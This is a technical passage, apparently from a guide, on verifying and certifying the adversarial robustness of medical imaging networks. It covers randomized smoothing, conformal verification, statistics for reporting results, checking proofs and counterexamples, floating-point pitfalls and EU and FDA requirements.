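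Smoothing also tends to lower accuracy, because ordinary networks perform poorly on images with Gaussian noise, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out. One remedy is to train f on noisy images, but a street-scene network that Fischer and colleagues trained this way labelled 91% of pixels correctly on clean images, compared with 97% for the ordinary version. The other remedy is to put a denoiser in front of f. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and f together count as a single function.

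### A certificate for every pixel

For a segmentation network, a tester could certify each pixel separately, but Fischer and colleagues describe two obstacles. First, the radius for the whole image would be the smallest radius of any pixel, so a single unstable pixel could make it too small to be useful. Second, the risk of error adds up across pixels. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, a 512 × 512 image, which has 262,144 pixels, could have about 262 false certificates.

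Their algorithm, SegCertify, fixes the radius in advance. The tester chooses a threshold τ of at least 0.5, and a pixel receives a label only if its most frequent class has a probability above τ. The model abstains on all other pixels. Every labelled pixel then has the same radius,

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

To decide whether a pixel passes, SegCertify computes a p-value, the chance of at least this much agreement among the copies if the true probability were only τ. With τ = 0.75 and 100 copies, a single pixel needs 89 matching labels for a p-value below 0.001. The Bonferroni correction for multiple tests divides this limit by the number of pixels, here 262,144, so each pixel needs 97 matching labels. The Holm correction, which Fischer and colleagues prefer, starts with the smallest p-values and relaxes the limit as pixels pass. Once 250,000 pixels have passed, the limit is 0.001/12,144, and 96 matching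 labels are enough. Under either correction, the chance that an image contains any false certificate is at most 0.1%.

A high threshold requires more copies. With τ = 0.95, even a pixel with the same label in all 100 copies has a p-value of 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, which is too high, so the model would abstain on every pixel. Fischer and colleagues used 500 copies for that threshold.

### The first medical results

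Laousy and colleagues appear to have been the first to apply this method to medical images, in 2023. They used chest X-rays from the JSRT, Montgomery and Shenzhen datasets, skin lesion images from a 2018 ISIC competition, and colonoscopy frames from CVC-ClinicDB. They used a fifth of each dataset for testing, which is about 49 images for JSRT.

Their denoiser is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step of this process, an image consists of the clean image multiplied by √a, plus noise with variance 1 − a, and a has a known value for each step. Each noisy copy goes through the following procedure:

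1. Find the step at which (1 − a)/a = σ². For σ = 1, this is the step with a = 0.5.
2. Multiply the noisy copy by √a, so that it matches that step.
3. Have the diffusion model predict the clean image in a single pass.
4. Segment the predicted image.

Removing the noise gradually gave worse results than removing it in a single pass. A ready-made diffusion model trained on everyday photographs still outperformed U-Net denoisers that the team had trained on JSRT.

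The threshold was 0.75, with 100 copies per image. The table gives the certified Dice score on JSRT for ResUNet++, a variant of the U-Net. This score compares the certified labels with the reference outline, so it measures correctness as well as stability.

| σ | R | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Abstained pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | – | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
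| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

The lungs and heart are large enough to remain recognisable after heavy noise and denoising. The clavicles are thin, and the denoiser loses the fine detail that defines them. The same would probably happen to small lesions and blood vessels.

On skin lesions, the certified Dice score of ResUNet++ fell from 0.85 at the smallest radius to 0.77 at the largest. DeepLabV2 is a clear exception to the claim by Laousy and colleagues that results stay good with all three of their segmentation networks. Its score for the lungs on the Shenzhen dataset was 0.80, 0.34 and 0.04 at the three radii, while ResUNet++ stayed at 0.90 or above.

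They also ran SegCertify without a denoiser, on a ResUNet++ trained with noise of σ = 0.25. At R = 0.17 it did slightly better than their own method, scoring 0.96 for the lungs and 0.83 for the clavicles. At R = 0.67 it scored only 0.07 for the lungs, but the comparison is uneven because that network had never trained on noise as strong as σ = 1. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) shows the same pattern on street scenes. Certified pixel accuracy was 77% with a denoiser and 88% without one at R = 0.17, but 47% and 6% at R = 0.67. The two methods used different segmentation networks, so the denoiser is not the only difference. For developers who need only a small radius, training on noise is still worth trying first.

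### How abstentions affect the score

The certified Dice score ignores abstentions, which apparently means that pixels without a label drop out of the calculation. This can make a segmentation look much better than it is. Suppose a clavicle covers 1,000 pixels. The model labels 700 of them correctly, calls 100 background and abstains on 200. Outside the clavicle, it wrongly labels 100 pixels as clavicle and abstains on 300. Without the abstained pixels, the Dice score is

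2 × 700 / (2 × 700 + 100 + 100) ≈ 0.88.

If all the abstained pixels count as errors, it is

2 × 700 / (2 × 700 + 300 + 400) ≈ 0.67.

The published scores may reflect this effect. The noise-trained ResUNet++ had a Dice score of 0.91 for the lungs on clean images, but its certified score with SegCertify was 0.96. A guarantee cannot make a network more accurate. Part of the gain may come from the added noise, since the network was trained on noisy images, but leaving out the difficult pixels probably helped too.

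The effect could be large for the clavicles. At R = 0.67 the model abstained on 12% of the image, or about 31,000 pixels, while two clavicles of 15 by 1.5 cm would cover only 3.5% of a JSRT image. The paper reports abstention only for the whole image, so it is unclear how many of these pixels lie on or near the clavicles. Its example images do show the abstained areas around them growing with the noise. A score that counts abstentions as errors would show how large the effect is.

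*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstentions by allowing a broader label where the exact one is uncertain. In a chest X-ray, a pixel whose predicted label varies between "clavicle" and "rib" could receive the label "bone".

### What a radius of 0.67 means for an X-ray

Laousy and colleagues write that certified scores stay high even for "highly perturbed images". The strong perturbation is the noise that the smoothed model adds, whereas the guarantee covers a far smaller change.

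If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel of a 512 × 512 single-channel image by s gives an L2 distance of s × √262,144 = 512s. A radius of 0.67 therefore allows a uniform shift of

0.67 / 512 ≈ 0.0013,

which is a third of a grey level. An ordinary image file cannot even store such a change. If the software copies the X-ray into three colour channels, as many networks pretrained on photographs require, the permitted shift falls to 0.0008. The brightness shifts in the earlier verification examples were 5 to 20 grey levels.

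To include every change within an L-infinity radius of 2/255, R would have to be 2/255 × 512 ≈ 4.0. With τ = 0.75, that requires σ ≈ 6. No denoiser could recover an X-ray from noise with a standard deviation six times the range from black to white.

The same radius allows large changes to a few pixels. On a JSRT image reduced to 512 × 512, a nodule 5 mm wide covers about 40 pixels. Erasing it gives an L2 distance of √40 times its contrast, so R = 0.67 includes the removal of a nodule up to 27 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. As in the earlier L-infinity examples, this is a problem for detecting nodules but not for outlining the lungs.

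Laousy and colleagues plan to extend their method to three-dimensional scans, where a given radius allows an even smaller uniform shift. In a scan with 128 voxels per side, a radius of 0.67 allows every voxel to shift by the same amount, about an eighth of a grey level.

### Medical smoothing since 2023

Few medical studies have used this approach. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, describes PromptSmooth, which adapts the text prompt of a medical vision-language model so that the model stays accurate on images with Gaussian noise. This replaces training the model on noisy images or adding a denoiser, and takes much less computation.

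*CalCErt* (2026) certifies a classifier's calibration instead of its diagnosis. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the diagnoses it makes with 80% confidence are correct. An attack could make the confidence values useless without changing any diagnosis, which matters if a clinic sends low-confidence cases to a radiologist. *CalCErt* describes this problem as unexplored in medical imaging.

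### Conformal verification of a lung segmentation network

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, use random samples to check the original network, without adding noise or a denoiser. One test case is a U-Net with 14.8 million parameters that outlines the lungs on 512 × 512 X-rays. On a computer with 512 GB of memory, α,β-CROWN and NNV both ran out of memory on this network.

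The method is called conformal verification because it relies on conformal inference, a statistical technique that predicts the range of a new value from the ranking of earlier ones. It works as follows:

1. Choose a perturbation set and a rule for drawing random images from it, usually with equal probability.
2. Run the network on some of these images. Each output consists of 262,144 scores, one per pixel.
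3. Find the main directions in which the outputs vary, and enclose the outputs in a convex region along those directions. The *surrogate model* takes the network's output and moves it to the nearest point of this region, so its own outputs never leave the region.
4. Draw m new images, the *calibration samples*. For each one, measure how far the network and the surrogate differ at every score, relative to the usual size of that difference, and keep only the largest value.
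5. Rank the m values and take the second largest. Widen the region by this amount in every score. The result, which the software stores as a star set, is the *reachable set*.
6. Read off the range of each pixel's score. If the whole range gives the original label, the pixel is robust. If the range includes both labels, the pixel's status is unknown.

Step 4 reduces each image to one number, so the guarantee covers all 262,144 scores at once. No correction for multiple tests is necessary.

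The guarantee has two levels. *Coverage* is the probability that the output for a new random image lies in the reachable set. It depends on which calibration samples the tester happened to draw, so the method adds a *confidence*, the probability that the coverage is as high as stated. The coverage can fall below a level c only if at most one of the m samples came from the most extreme 1 − c of all possible draws. The chance of that is

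cᵐ + m(1 − c)cᵐ⁻¹.

For m = 8,000 and c = 0.999, the formula gives 0.003, so the lung results have 99.9% coverage at 99.7% confidence. Tumlin and colleagues, who built the method into NNV3, use 99.9% for both coverage and confidence. This requires 9,230 samples, the smallest number for which the formula gives less than 0.001.

Raising the coverage takes many more samples than raising the confidence. A confidence of 99.9999% takes about 16,700 samples, while a coverage of 99.99% takes about 92,000. Raising both takes still more, and an example in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, uses 200,000.

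The lung network took 5.6 minutes per X-ray on average, and a smaller network for images of retinal blood vessels took 9.8 minutes. In one lung test, the perturbation altered 15,726 bright pixels, 6% of the image, and apparently made them black or nearly black, as in the kidney tests. The main score is the percentage of all pixels, including the background, that are robust. Like the fragility score for kidneys, it compares the network only with its own original output.

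The reachable set can be wider than necessary. For one street scene, Hashemi and colleagues sampled a million more images, and only about three outputs fell outside the set, although 99.9% coverage would allow a thousand. The set's ranges were nearly twice as wide as those in the sample. Some pixels with unknown status are therefore probably stable.

In NNV3, a property that passes this check gets the answer "unsat", as it would after a proof. Tumlin and colleagues warn that the set "may omit the outputs of some inputs", so a tester has to record which mode produced the answer. They tried this mode on an object detector, and it took about two minutes per property. For lung X-rays, they rely on the results of Hashemi and colleagues.

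### Random draws and the worst case

The 99.9% coverage applies only to randomly drawn images, not to the worst case, and the difference between the two is very large when images have many pixels.

Suppose the margin is 0.4 and is a linear function of the 262,144 pixels. The worst image within a certain L2 distance lowers the margin by 1, so a counterexample exists. A random image within the same distance changes many pixels, but the effects of these changes on the margin mostly cancel out. The change in the margin has a standard deviation of only 1/512 ≈ 0.002, so a drop of 0.4 is about 200 standard deviations away. The answer would stay the same on all 9,230 samples, and even on 9 billion. An attack that follows the gradient would find the counterexample in one step.

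This probably explains much of the gap in a comparison on street scenes, which shows the percentage of pixels that each method could not certify:

| L2 radius | SegCertify | Adaptive hierarchical certification | Conformal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.07% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.08% |

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ. The smoothing methods cover every image within the radius, and their 0.1% is the chance that the sampling was misleading. Conformal verification covers 99% of random images in this comparison, less than in the lung tests. The low percentages in the last column therefore do not make it the better method, although it has the advantage of applying to the network the hospital actually uses. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes several other methods that replace worst-case guarantees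 with statistical ones.

Hashemi and colleagues suggest a stricter version of conformal inference that would also cover probability distributions similar to the assumed one, but it would not cover a single image that an attacker picks.

The gap between random and worst-case images is much smaller when only a few parameters control the change. For a uniform brightness shift of up to 20 grey levels either way, 99.9% coverage means that at most 0.1% of the range, or 0.04 grey levels in total, produces outputs outside the reachable set. Conformal verification is also well suited to random sensor noise, provided the tester draws the samples from a realistic model of the hospital's scanners, because the coverage then refers to noise that patients' scans will contain. If the samples come from a uniform distribution and the scanner's noise does not, the 99.9% coverage no longer applies.

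## Checking and reporting a robustness result

An attack and a verifier together sort test images into those with a counterexample, those with a proof of robustness and those neither tool could settle. The counts for each group can mislead if the test set is small, the verifier has a bug or the network came from a lucky training run.

### From counts to a range

Suppose a network classifies 170 of 200 X-rays correctly. An attack succeeds on 75 of the 170, a verifier proves 80 robust, and 15 remain undecided. Robust accuracy then lies between 80/200 = 40% and 95/200 = 47.5%.

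Both percentages use all 200 X-rays. Dividing by the 170 correctly classified ones gives 47.1% to 55.9%, which measures how often a correct diagnosis is stable. These percentages are higher even though the network is the same, so a test report should state the denominator.

The range describes only these 200 X-rays. To extend it to similar patients, a tester can take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for 80/200 and the upper end of the interval for 95/200. With Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, this gives a range of about 33% to 54%. Deciding the last 15 X-rays would narrow the range by only about 7 percentage points, because most of its width comes from the size of the test set.

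A test that finds no counterexample in 20 images rules out only failure rates above about 14%, at one-sided 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failure in n images is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is still 5% when n is 20 and r is 13.9%. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used 20 images per test, so this limit applies to their X-ray networks, which passed on every image under noise of one grey level. Running two verifiers on the same 20 images does not lower the limit.

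If a test finds no failures in 100 independent images, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3%. The limit is 1.5% for 200 images and about 1% for 300. But if the 200 images are X-rays from 50 patients, with four nearly identical images each, the evidence is closer to that from 50 images, for which the limit is 5.8%.

### Confirming a counterexample

To check a counterexample, a tester confirms that it lies in the perturbation set and runs the network on it. The result can be unclear when a value is very close to a limit. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP, the verification competition, accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem being checked. A network may be robust on the exact set but fail just outside it, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could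 both count as correct.

In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly inside the set. The organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files. If the outputs met the failure condition exactly, the counterexample overruled any reported proof. If they missed it by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the counterexample did not count against a proof. For example, if effusion scores 1.70000 and no finding scores 1.69995, effusion still leads by 0.00005, so the counterexample falls within the tolerance but does not disprove robustness.

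Testers should also run each counterexample through the complete clinical software, including its preprocessing. If the hospital's files store grey levels as whole numbers, testers should round the counterexample's pixel values and run it again. If the failure disappears after rounding, the original counterexample still disproves the claim for the full perturbation set, but the hospital's files could not store it.

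### Confirming a proof

Running the network on a single image can't confirm a proof of robustness, so some verifiers write a proof certificate that a separate, much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that copies the verifier's case splits. Each final branch lists multipliers that combine the linear conditions into an obvious contradiction.

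In the earlier one-neuron example, the margin was y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.3, and the verifier had to rule out y ≤ 0.

1. For x ≤ 0, the margin satisfies y + 0.5x = 0.3. Adding y ≤ 0 to half of x ≤ 0 gives y + 0.5x ≤ 0, and therefore 0.3 ≤ 0, which is false.
2. For x ≥ 0, the margin satisfies y − 0.5x = 0.3. Adding y ≤ 0 to half of −x ≤ 0 again gives 0.3 ≤ 0.

The checker only has to confirm that these two sums are correct and that the two branches cover every x. It does not matter how the verifier found the multipliers 1 and 0.5.

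Many verifiers do not offer such certificates. The organisers of VNN-COMP name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

If no certificate is available, an assessor can test the verifier on networks with known counterexamples. Zhou, Shen and colleagues built 26 small networks for this purpose (*SoundnessBench*, 2024). For each network, they chose ten random inputs and planted a counterexample near the edge of each input's perturbation set. They trained the network to misclassify the planted points by a small margin and used adversarial training to make it robust elsewhere. They attacked every planted point with AutoAttack and with PGD from 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept the 206 of 260 counterexamples that these attacks missed.

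The 206 misses do not show how often such thorough attacks fail on ordinary networks, because the tested networks were trained to hide the counterexamples.

Any proof for one of the 206 cases is false. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of false proofs:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Two transformers and one network with tanh |
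| α,β-CROWN | 10 | Two networks with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | Two networks with average pooling |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from runs that split neurons. When the tools split inputs instead, α,β-CROWN gave 7 false proofs and NeuralSAT gave 4. PyRAT and the newer version of Marabou could not read the transformers, so the benchmark tested them on fewer networks.

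α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a software library that assumed an average-pooling layer moves its window by exactly the window's width. When the two numbers differed, the library silently computed wrong bounds. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Inception-v3, a network design common in medical imaging, has pooling layers of this kind, so a medical test with an old version could be affected.

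Comparing the results of these two verifiers would not have exposed the bug. A second verifier is a useful check only if it computes its bounds with different code.

An assessor can also test the verifier on the medical network itself. After an attack finds counterexamples for some images, the assessor runs the verifier on those images at the same radius, with its built-in attack switched off. Any proof of robustness it then reports is false. This test covers the layers that the product uses.

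In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in 60 problems from the benchmark, more than any other tool, but it received one penalty. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. A penalty can mean a false proof or a reported failure without a valid counterexample, so these counts do not show how many proofs were false.

### Rounding in the installed network

Verifiers usually analyse an ideal network that computes with exact numbers, whereas the installed network rounds its results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a correct proof for the ideal network need not hold for the installed one. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1. The order of the operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in both formats. Parallel hardware may add numbers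 in a different order each time.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the number format or order of addition used to run them and change their predictions accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to detect this behavior. Such an attack requires control over the network's weights, so it matters mainly when the hospital does not trust the network's supplier.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters without such manipulation. The study uses Lipschitz constants. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, it changes between two inputs by at most L times their L2 distance. So if the margin at x is greater than L·ε, the class cannot change within an L2 distance of ε from x.

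The tests used an existing certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which assumes that the network computes with exact numbers. On three networks for digits, clothing and small photographs, rounding made some of its certificates false, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificate. With 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at radii of 0.0004 to 0.009, so a manufacturer that switches to a shorter number format to save time should repeat the check.

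Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but the rounding errors from the large numbers remain. Accuracy barely changed (98.33% instead of 98.40%), and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. On the photographs, the same change produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9%.

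The remedy is to require the margin to exceed L·ε plus an allowance for the largest possible rounding error. This removed few certificates, except on the network for photographs.

Another approach is to check the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) translates networks into C and applies general software verifiers to the code. Half of the tools gave a noticeable number of wrong answers, and according to the paper, existing tools can't yet handle the scale of the problem. For now, a medical tester can record the number format and hardware, rerun the test images on the installed system, and treat proofs with a very small remaining margin as undecided.

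### Retraining with another random seed

A robustness result may also change when the developer trains the same network again. Le and Cao's ten networks for recognizing digits, mentioned earlier, differed only in the random seed, but the number of images a verifier could prove robust varied widely between them. The same study trained ten more networks to detect frost in satellite images of Mars. All twenty were four-layer ResNets, and training stopped at a fixed accuracy (99.4% for digits and 84% for Mars). The table gives the share of 100 test images that α,β-CROWN proved robust at several L-infinity radii.

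| Images | Radius | Proved robust, mean | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Small differences in stability become large differences in the score when the chosen radius is in a range where the score falls steeply. The best and worst digit networks differ by up to 83 points, but the mean score falls by 59 points between radii 0.006 and 0.008. A difference of 29 points therefore corresponds to a shift in radius of only about 0.001, or a quarter of a grey level. Reporting results at several radii would show this effect.

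To see whether the same networks would do well on other images, Le and Cao compared the networks' scores on the first 50 images with their scores on the other 50. For digits, the correlation was at least 0.97, so the networks really did differ. For Mars, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. With 100 images, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points among ten equally robust networks. The Mars networks varied by 5 to 6 points at most radii, so much of that spread may be due to chance.

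The study also lists eleven papers on certified robustness that reported gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. Le and Cao call such gains unconvincing. This judgment may be too strong, because their own networks were trained in the ordinary way, and networks trained for certified robustness may vary less. Still, comparing one network per method gives weak evidence. Even with ten networks, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 34% to 75% for digits at 0.007.

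A valid proof about the installed network holds regardless of how networks trained with other seeds would behave. But the manufacturer needs new proofs after every retraining. If it trains ten networks and selects the most robust, it also needs new test images, because the selected network's score on the images used for selection will tend to be too high. Neither dataset was medical, so it is unknown how much a medical network's robustness would vary between seeds.

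### A valid certificate and a failing decoder

A correct certificate can give little information about the diagnosis. In the July 2026 preprint *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra studied decoders that read brain signals. Nine people imagined one of four movements while electrodes recorded their brain activity. For each person, Bindra trained a small network called EEGNet on one recording session and tested it on another.

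The certificate was a bound on output movement: if the input changes by at most ε, the list of output scores moves by at most L·ε. This bound held for all nine people at every ε tested. But under a PGD attack with ε = 0.25, mean accuracy fell from 59.4% to 33.7%, where guessing gives 25%. (The preprint's abstract calls this a drop of 25.7%, but it is 25.7 percentage points, or 43% of the original accuracy.)

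The margin condition explains how both results can be true. If the scores move by a vector d, the margin between classes a and b changes by d_a − d_b. This is at most √2 times the length of d, and it reaches that limit when one score falls as much as the other rises. A guarantee that the class will not change therefore requires

margin > √2 · L · ε.

Suppose L is 20 and ε is 0.25. The scores can then move by up to 5, and the margin must exceed 7.1 to guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. A recording has scores of 2.0 for "left hand" and 0.8 for "right hand", with the other two classes far below. An attack changes these scores to 1.2 and 1.5, which changes the prediction. The scores have moved by √(0.8² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.06, well within the limit of 5, but the original margin of 1.2 was too small for the guarantee to apply.

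Bindra also checked the margin condition, and no recording met it at any ε above zero. The study therefore could not refute a certificate of an unchanged class, because that would take an attack that changes the class of a recording that met the condition. The bound on output movement follows mathematically from L. If L is correct, the bound holds for any decoder, even a bad one, so staying within it is no evidence of robustness.

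Bindra acknowledges that the two results do not contradict each other and that the estimate of L was loose. The estimate multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, but there may be no single input that is the worst case for every layer. A margin check based on L can be informative when L is small enough. In Murray's tests, for example, the certifier by Tobler and colleagues covered about 95% of the test digits at a radius of 0.3.

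The preprint also claims that the gap between certificate and accuracy appears in all three types of decoder it tested. But the two conventional decoders had no certificates, so their losses of 33 and 24 points show only that they are sensitive to attacks. The preprint does not state which distance measure limited the PGD attack. This matters because a bound for L2 distance does not apply to an L-infinity attack of the same size.

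Recording faults are a more practical concern than attacks. In simulation, removing electrode channels at a severity of 0.25, presumably a quarter of them, lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 24.5 points, almost as much as the attack did.

### Could the change alter the true diagnosis?

Even a certificate that the predicted class stays the same can mislead if the allowed perturbations are large enough to erase a lesion, like the faint nodule in the earlier examples. At an L-infinity radius of ε, the lesion can darken by ε while the background brightens by ε, so the contrast between them can fall by 2ε. A tester should choose ε below half the contrast of the faintest lesion that the network must find.

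The same problem affects counterexamples. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues asked how many of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples were real errors. A counterexample may not be a real error if, for example, a changed image of a 0 looks enough like a 6 that "6" is a reasonable answer. To approximate expert judgement, they used groups of 9 and 13 other networks and accepted any label that about 30% of the group chose.

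They report that 6.9% of the counterexamples for digits and 1.95% of those for small photographs were not real errors. These rates match only the first network and radius in each of their tables. Across all networks and radii, the rates calculated from the counts are 5.7% and 3.4%. When they checked the results for that first network by eye, they found more such cases: 79 of 695 for digits (11%) and 35 of 615 for photographs (6%).

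Their remedy is to accept several labels for an ambiguous image. Suppose radiologists disagree on whether a hazy area on an X-ray is effusion or pneumonia, and the network scores effusion, no finding and pneumonia in that order. The failure condition in the property file then becomes:

```
(assert (and (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[1] Y[2])))
```

The verifier now searches only for an image on which "no finding" scores at least as high as both diseases. On one digit network, this approach raised the number of proofs from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000. The proven claim is weaker, however, because a switch from effusion to pneumonia no longer counts as a failure, even if the treatments differ. Doctors should choose the acceptable labels before the test, because labels chosen by other networks may repeat the tested network's mistakes.

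Radiologists should also read a sample of counterexamples mixed with unaltered images, without knowing which is which. If their diagnosis changes along with the network's, the perturbation set is too large for that image.

### What regulators ask

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) has applied since 26 May 2021. Section 17 of its Annex I requires software to perform repeatably and reliably in its intended use. Manufacturers must develop the software according to the state of the art, including verification and validation. "Verification" here has its usual engineering meaning of checking that a product meets its specification, which ordinary testing can do.

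The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as it must for most diagnostic software. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness throughout their life and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, manufacturers must also take measures against adversarial examples.

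As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028, and in December 2025 it proposed removing medical devices from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. Manufacturers should check the current legal text before relying on the original date.

In the United States, the most specific text is a draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2025. It recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and conditions of use, reporting results for subgroups, and planning for changes in performance after release. It also lists model evasion (inputs crafted to cause an error) as a security risk. FDA guidance is not binding, and the draft may change. Since March 2023, section 524B of the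 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required security evidence for devices that can connect to the internet.

None of these texts requires a formal proof of robustness or sets a perturbation radius or minimum robust accuracy. A manufacturer can submit a proof as supporting evidence but still needs data on how the device performs on patients.

### What a test report must contain

The entries on the right are hypothetical and continue the example of the 200 X-rays.

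| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Network | Version and checksum of the weights, 32-bit numbers, preprocessing included |
| Claim | The correct diagnosis keeps the highest score on every image in the set |
| Perturbation set | L-infinity radius of 2/255 before normalisation, pixel values kept between 0 and 1 |
| Clinical reason for the set | Faintest relevant lesion has a contrast of 12 grey levels; two radiologists read a sample of altered images |
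| Test data | 200 X-rays from 200 patients, with hospital, scanner, dates, source of labels and check for overlap with training data |
| Attack | AutoAttack, with version, the component attacks that ran, steps and restarts |
| Verifier | α,β-CROWN, with version, hardware and a limit of five minutes per image; for a sampling method, also the number of samples, coverage and confidence |
| Counts | 30 misclassified, 75 broken, 80 proved, 15 undecided |
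| Result | Robust accuracy of 40% to 47.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 54%, and separate results for each diagnosis |
| Other radii | The same counts at 0.5/255, 1/255 and 4/255 |
| Checks on the tools | All 75 counterexamples confirmed in the clinical software; no false proofs on known counterexamples |
| Retraining | Separate results for five networks with different seeds, and how the manufacturer chose the final one |
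| Changes not covered | Rotation, patient movement and other scanners, with the results of any separate tests |
| Files | ONNX file, property files, counterexamples, proof certificates if available, and logs |
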